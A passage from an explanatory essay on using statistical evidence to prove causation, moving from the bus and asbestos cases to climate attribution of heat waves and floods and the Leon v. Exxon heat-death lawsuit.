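In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher kept the contrast but explained it differently. They proposed that good evidence is sensitive, meaning that we would probably not have had it if the claim were false. If another company's bus had been there, the witness would probably have named a different company, but the defendant would still have owned four-fifths of the buses. They think courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. If spectators know that a court will hold them liable on the attendance figures whether or not they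 pay, they have no reason to pay.

Martin Smith's account relies on what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim's turning out to be false would require an explanation. If the witness was wrong, there should be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie. But no explanation is needed if the bus belonged to the smaller company, because one in five buses does.

Risk ratios fail all three tests. The Lipitor studies would have had the same results whether or not the drug caused Hempstead's diabetes, and those results would need no special explanation if her weight had caused it. The antibodies in the vaccine patients do much better on the tests, because someone whose clot had an ordinary cause would rarely have antibodies that activate platelets.

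The usual reply is that all evidence is statistical. We trust a witness because people with a clear view are usually right, and if this witness is right four times out of five, the testimony seems to be worth no more than the company's share of the buses. Sanders and colleagues point out that even matching a bullet to a gun means reasoning from general data to one case. This is a good answer to the view that statistics are a weaker kind of evidence. It answers the worry about incentives less well, and people don't find it persuasive in practice. In experiments that the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, people gave about the same probability in both versions of the bus case but were far less willing to hold the company liable when the evidence was its share of the traffic.

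Toxic exposure cases also differ from the rodeo and bus cases. The rodeo spectator may have done nothing wrong, but a company that negligently exposed a claimant to a carcinogen did wrong and raised that person's risk. A common cancer may carry no trace of its cause, so a rule against relying on statistics alone would deny nearly all the victims a remedy.

The rule of two also creates an incentive problem. If an exposure never prevents the disease, a ratio of 1.9 means it caused 47 percent of the cases among exposed people, and the company pays nothing. At 2.1 it caused 52 percent, and the company pays for every case. Some scholars would instead award each claimant a share of the damages based on the probability of causation, but most American courts have resisted the idea.

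### Asbestos in an English office

The UK Supreme Court faced these questions in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello died of mesothelioma after working in the office of a factory that made steel drums, where she breathed in small amounts of asbestos dust. As in most cases of this disease, there was little doubt that asbestos was responsible, but the court had to decide whether to blame the dust at work or the traces of asbestos she had breathed in from the air around the town. The trial judge found that her work had raised her risk by 18 percent and dismissed the claim because her employer had not doubled the risk.

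Her daughter won on appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed. English law has had a special rule for mesothelioma since 2002, when the House of Lords heard the claims of men who had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers. The men could not show which employer's dust had made them ill. Under the rule, a claimant need only show that an employer wrongfully and materially increased the risk. The Supreme Court held that the rule applies even when there is only one employer and the rest of the asbestos came from the general environment, and that an 18 percent increase was enough.

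The judges also disagreed about what would happen without the special rule. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to inferring causation from a doubled risk for some other diseases, provided the epidemiology was really sound. Lord Rodger thought a court would need something more, because statistics do not deal with the individual case. Lord Kerr warned that epidemiological evidence could seem more authoritative than it was.

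The special rule avoids the problem by changing what the claimant has to prove. Costello's employer was responsible for about 15 percent of her total risk, so on the figures alone it probably did not cause her death. Under a 2006 act of Parliament, it was still liable for all the damages.

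## Can a single heat wave or flood be attributed to climate change?

To find out what asbestos does, researchers can compare people who have breathed it in with people who haven't. Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they make their comparisons mostly with computer models. The physicist Myles Allen proposed a way of doing this for weather events in a 2003 article called *Liability for climate change*. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, describe the method, which has four steps:

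1. Choose a measure, such as Europe's average summer temperature, and a threshold. Every summer above the threshold counts as an event.
2. Run a climate model many times under actual conditions. The share of runs with an event is p₁.
3. Run it again without the human influence in question, such as greenhouse gas emissions. The share with an event is now p₀.
4. Report the risk ratio, p₁/p₀, and the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − p₀/p₁.

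Researchers can often run only 10 to 100 simulations of each kind, which is too few to count events that happen once in a century. So they fit a curve to the simulated summers and use it to estimate how often the rarest ones occur.

Other researchers estimate the two probabilities from weather records. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) recommends using both records and models, because records give results quickly and we can be more confident in those results if the models agree with them.

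### How the choice of class changes the answer

The fraction describes every summer above the threshold, not just the one in question. In an invented example, warming has raised the average summer temperature by 1°C, and summer temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°C.

| Summers warmer than | Without warming, p₀ | With warming, p₁ | Risk ratio | Fraction of attributable risk |
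|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C below the old average | 97.7% | 99.9% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| The old average | 50% | 84% | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 2°C above it | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 | 0.86 |
| 4°C above it | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 | 0.98 |

A summer 4.5°C above the old average belongs to all four classes, so researchers could attribute from 2 to 98 percent of its risk to warming, depending on which class they use. After a record summer, the highest threshold is the natural choice. But researchers also have to choose a region and a period. One hot afternoon in Paris can be part of a three-day heat wave in the city or a warm season across the continent.

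### Did emissions cause the 2003 heat wave?

Hannart and colleagues argue that the fraction of attributable risk is the probability of causation, meaning the probability that an event would not have happened without emissions. Scientists often say that emissions made a heat wave more likely but that nobody can say emissions caused it, which Hannart and colleagues think is often too cautious.

As with any exposure, the fraction is exact only if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds. If only monotonicity fails, the fraction is a lower limit. Confounding isn't a problem in the simulations, because the modellers set the level of greenhouse gases. Monotonicity means that emissions never prevent a heat wave that would otherwise have happened. Hannart and colleagues consider this realistic for many kinds of event.

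They apply this to the European heat wave of 2003, which they define as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal. An earlier study estimated that such a summer would come once in 100 to 1,000 years with human influence, and once in 350 to 2,500 years without it. For simplicity they choose 125 and 1,250 years, so p₁ is 0.008 and p₀ is 0.0008. The probability of causation is then

1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9

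This figure depends heavily on their choice. If they had chosen 500 and 1,000 years, which are also within the ranges, the figure would have been 0.5.

They also calculate Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which earlier separated the match from the oxygen. Here it is the chance that emissions would have produced a heat wave in a summer that had neither:

1 − (1 − 0.008)/(1 − 0.0008) = 0.0072

So emissions were very likely necessary for the heat wave but almost certainly not sufficient. Hannart and colleagues compare this to a man firing a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hitting someone a kilometer away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, but what matters in court is that the victim would be unhurt without it. A government planning for future summers also needs to know how likely emissions are to produce heat waves.

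The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth objected that every weather event has many causes, so nobody can say that emissions or anything else caused it. Hannart and colleagues reply that this would be true only if a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient, a requirement they consider too strict.

The answer also changes if the question is why Europe had at least one such summer in the 200 years up to 2003. Assuming constant yearly chances, the probability of at least one is about 80 percent with emissions and 15 percent without, so the probability of causation and the probability of sufficiency are both about 0.8. Hannart and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic, because the climate was cooler for most of that time. Allowing for this would lower the probability of causation slightly and the probability of sufficiency perhaps a good deal.

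### Two answers about Russia

In July 2010, western Russia was more than 5°C hotter than usual. About 55,000 people died, and crop production fell by a quarter. Carbon Brief's *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* quotes two studies from the following year. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the heat wave was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80 percent probability that the July record would not have occurred without climate warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's.

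Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) showed in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that both approaches could be right. They used about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s and 1,200 of the 2000s, from a climate model that volunteers ran on their own computers. A July as hot as July 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the simulated 1960s and once in 33 years in the simulated 2000s. The risk had tripled, so the fraction of attributable risk was 1 − 33/99, or 0.67.

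They also compared equally rare events and found that a once-in-33-years July was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. Warming therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the extra heat but two-thirds of the risk. Dole's team had mainly studied the size of the heat wave, and Rahmstorf and Coumou how often such heat waves occur. As in the invented table, a small rise in the average can greatly increase the chance of an extreme.

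Otto and colleagues call their figures illustrative. Their model ran 3°C too hot, and the results depend on how they corrected for this. Weather records gave a similar increase in the heat wave's estimated frequency, from once in about 1,000 years without a warming trend to once in about 250 with it. But the researchers chose the region after seeing the heat wave, just as people identify a cancer cluster after seeing the cases. The region covers less than 1 percent of the world's land, so an event that rare could happen somewhere every few years.

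Otto and colleagues thought that Rahmstorf and Coumou should have said that warming accounted for 80 percent of the risk, instead of giving a probability that the record would not have occurred without warming. Three years later, Otto coauthored the paper by Hannart and colleagues, which defends giving such probabilities.

Climate Change Post summarizes a 2016 study that considered the dry soil in Russia that summer. Dry soil makes heat waves worse because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. Dry soil alone multiplied the risk by six, climate change alone roughly tripled it, and together they multiplied it by 13. If we take the dry soil as given, warming raised the risk from six to 13 times the original level, and the fraction attributable to warming falls from 0.67 to 0.54. The fraction attributable to dry soil in the warmer climate is about 0.77. These two fractions add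 up to more than 1, as the fractions for smoking and asbestos did.

### Taking the weather as given

In 2015, Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd proposed taking the whole weather pattern as given, not just the soil, and asking how warming changed its effects. This is now called the storyline approach. Climate models can't reliably predict whether warming makes a particular wind pattern more common, but scientists understand much better what warmer air and seas do once the pattern is in place. For example, air can hold about 7 percent more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, so the same storm can drop more rain.

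Shepherd has compared the storyline approach, which examines the causes of a particular extreme event, to an accident investigation. The Rogers Commission, for instance, investigated what destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in Florida rather than how often such mornings occur there.

Let N be the weather pattern and E the event, and suppose that E happens only when N does. Then

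p₁/p₀ = [P₁(N)/P₀(N)] × [P₁(E | N)/P₀(E | N)]

where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities with and without human influence. The first ratio is the change in how often the pattern occurs, and the second is the change in how likely the pattern is to bring the event. A storyline study examines the second and leaves out the first. It usually reports a change in size instead of probability, such as extra millimeters of rain.

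Suppose warming halves the number of storms of some kind but makes each one 50 percent more likely to cause a flood. The risk ratio for floods is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so warming has made floods less common even though each storm is more dangerous.

Something like this may have happened in Colorado, where days of heavy rain flooded Boulder and other towns in September 2013. Martin Hoerling and colleagues used the probability approach and found that warming had probably made such rain less likely there. Pardeep Pall and colleagues later took the large-scale weather as given and found that warming had increased the rainfall by about 30 percent. Both findings could be true. For a homeowner whose house flooded, the answer depends on whether the imagined world without warming has the same storm or weather drawn again at random. Dawid and Musio pointed out the same ambiguity with the coin toss.

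### False alarms and missed effects

Scientists usually assume that human activity had no effect on an event until they find strong evidence that it did. This prevents false alarms, but it also makes them miss many real effects when events are rare. According to RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, it takes about 500 years of observations to reliably detect a change even in events that happen once in 50 years.

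Suppose warming doubles the rate of such an event, from an average of one in 50 years to two. A researcher who wants less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm must see at least four events in 50 years before concluding that the rate has risen. Even at the doubled rate, the chance of seeing that many is only 14 percent, so the researcher will probably miss the effect.

Trenberth has argued that scientists should no longer start by assuming that warming had no effect on an event, because we already know that people have warmed the planet. His critics worry that the storyline approach will produce false alarms, since scientists using it can attribute a flood to warming even when warming made that flood less likely. Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes argued in 2018 that neither false alarms nor missed effects are always the worse error, and that the better method depends on the question. That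 seems right, since an engineer deciding how high to build a bridge needs to know how often floods will come, but one explaining why a bridge washed away may only need to know how much of the water came from warming.

The storyline approach can also miss effects. Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, argues that warming weakens the summer jet stream, the high-altitude wind that moves weather systems along, so hot or wet weather gets stuck in one place. By his team's count, episodes of one such kind have increased from about one a summer to three in half a century. A study that takes the jet stream as given will leave out any such effect. Mann says the climate models used in the probability approach also capture this effect poorly, so they probably understate the effect of warming on persistent summer extremes.

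### What the National Academies concluded

In July 2026, the US National Academies published their first major review of extreme event attribution since 2016. According to their news release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), methods have improved a great deal, but confidence still depends on the type of event. This table draws on the release and accounts in VX News' *VX Excerpt* and the science magazine Eos.

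| Type of event | Confidence in attributing one specific event |
|---|---|
| Extreme heat | Highest |
| Extreme cold, heavy rain over large areas | High |
| Drought | Intermediate |
| Hurricanes, wildfires | Better than for storms further down, but still low |
| Snow and ice, large storms outside the tropics | Lower |
| Thunderstorms, tornadoes | Lowest |

Warmer air affects heat and heavy rain directly, whereas thunderstorms and tornadoes are too small for most global models to simulate. The committee also rated how well scientists understand how warming affects each type of event in general. For every type, confidence about specific events was lower than this general understanding. For wildfires, for example, Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that the committee was confident in attributing the increase in hot, dry weather that drives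 large fires, but not the behavior of individual fires.

Mann thinks the review was too cautious about the jet stream. Other critics, including Benjamin Zycher of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, say it endorsed something impossible. Zycher's *The National Academy of Sciences endorses the impossible* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes the 2016 review, which said that definitive attribution of a specific event "in a deterministic manner is generally not possible". But an estimate that emissions made a heat wave ten times as likely is probabilistic, so the two reviews don't contradict each other on this point.

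Roger Pielke Jr., of the same think tank, had already made a more interesting objection in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* while the committee was at work. He points out that the atmosphere is chaotic, so small disturbances eventually change all the weather. Without human influence, Hurricane Dorian would not have existed in 2019, though another hurricane might have. He therefore rejects a study that simulated Dorian with cooler seas to estimate how warming had affected its rainfall. He compares the study's approach to asking what color your eyes would be if your mother had married someone else.

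Pielke is right that this exact storm would not have existed without human activity. By the but-for test, that makes human activity a cause of Dorian and of every other recent storm. He accepts that human activities cause weather events in this sense, though not in a predictable way. A ship's voyage a century ago would also count as a cause, because it disturbed the air. Suppose the 2003 heat wave had a probability of 0.008, and that without the voyage the weather would have been an entirely fresh draw. The voyage's probability of causation would then be 1 − 0.008, or 0.992. This is the same problem as with the sugar pill, and a good reason to ask a different question.

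We can ask instead whether Europe would have had such a hot summer without the emissions, or how much rain a storm like Dorian would have dropped over cooler seas. Neither question requires the same event to occur in the world without emissions. But Pielke's argument does weaken the case for monotonicity. If the weather would have been completely different without emissions, they must have prevented some heat waves as well as causing others, so 0.9 is only a lower limit on the probability of causation for the 2003 heat wave.

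### From emissions to one death

On June 28, 2021, the temperature in Seattle reached 108°F (42°C) during a heat wave caused by a "heat dome", a mass of hot air trapped under high pressure. Juliana Leon had driven 100 miles to a doctor's appointment. Her car's air conditioning was broken, so she drove home with the windows down, according to an Associated Press report in the Butler Eagle (2025). She pulled over in a residential area, where a bystander later found her unconscious, and she died. The medical examiner ruled that she died of hyperthermia, or overheating, according to *First Wrongful Death Climate Case Against Big Oil Wins Major Rulings* (2026) by the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports such lawsuits.

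In May 2025 her daughter, Misti Leon, sued several oil companies. *Her Mother Died in a Heat Wave. Is Big Oil Responsible?* (Shah, 2025) describes the case as the first suit against oil companies over an individual's death in an event driven by climate change. Leon claims that the companies knew for decades what their products would do to the climate, deceived the public and so delayed measures that could have saved her mother. To win, she needs evidence for a chain of causes.

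| Link | Main evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' deception led to more emissions | Company records, and a judgment about what people would otherwise have done | Historical facts |
| Emissions warmed the climate | Temperature records and climate models | Global estimates |
| Warming made this heat wave possible, or hotter | Attribution studies | Estimates for a class of events, or simulations of this one |
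| Heat killed Juliana Leon | The medical examiner's finding and the conditions in her car | Facts of the case |
| She would have survived without the extra heat | Studies of heat deaths, along with her health and time in the car | Both |

The companies object to treating the emissions as theirs, arguing in their *Reply in Support of Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the alleged harm came from the combined emissions of every state and country. Suppose one company is responsible for 3 percent of the warming in the invented table. Without that company, the chance of a summer more than 4°C above the old average would be only about 9 percent lower, but without ten such companies it would be 64 percent lower. The ten together would pass the one-half that courts usually require, though each alone would fall well short of it.

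Even those figures aren't enough to evaluate the claim about deception. For that, we have to estimate how much less oil people would have burned if the companies had told the truth, even though they still needed energy. The states that sued tobacco companies faced a similar problem.

The evidence on the heat wave is stronger, but the two approaches again give different kinds of answer. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a study which concluded, days after the event, that it would have been "virtually impossible without human-caused climate change". A blog post, *The DOE Report* (2025), quotes a later study by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues, who found that the temperatures were far above the upper limit of the curves they had fitted to earlier records. On such a curve, both p₁ and p₀ are zero, so we can't calculate a risk ratio. They had little confidence in that method for this event, and instead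 simulated the same heat wave with and without warming, finding that warming had made it about 0.8 to 1°C hotter.

If that applied in Seattle, the day would have reached between 106 and 107°F without warming. Juliana Leon would almost certainly not have died of hyperthermia that day if there had been no heat wave, but she might still have died if the day had been only slightly cooler. If her daughter relied on population figures alone, she would need to show that the extra heat at least doubled the risk of such a death. Details such as how long Leon was in the car could strengthen or weaken the case. The broken air conditioning doesn't defeat the claim, because both it and the extra heat may have been necessary for her death.

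This link would be difficult to establish even without a lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) explains that attributing deaths is much more complicated than attributing weather, because deaths also depend on people's exposure and vulnerability.

On July 8, 2026, Judge Matthew Lapin refused to dismiss the case. Clark (2026), in *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry*, quotes him describing it as about "a single individual" and "a single weather event". At this stage he had to decide only whether the daughter's allegations, if true, could support her claims. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2025), he was "skeptical" that she could prove causation. In August he clarified that when he wrote about whether the heat dome would have occurred, he meant "occurred as it did". Under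 that wording, she doesn't have to show that there would have been no heat wave without climate change, but the effect of the extra heat on her mother matters more.

The judge dismissed ConocoPhillips and a pipeline company in July. BP, Chevron, Phillips 66 and Shell left the case in September by agreement with the daughter. ExxonMobil and the fuel distributor TransMontaigne remained, and the case was still pending in late November 2026. The defendants had given notice that they would ask an appeals court to review the July ruling.

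The case may end before a jury hears any evidence about the heat. The US Supreme Court has agreed to consider *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which oil companies argue that federal law bars local governments from bringing climate claims in state courts. Politico's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026) reports that a decision is expected in 2027 and that the science is not at issue.
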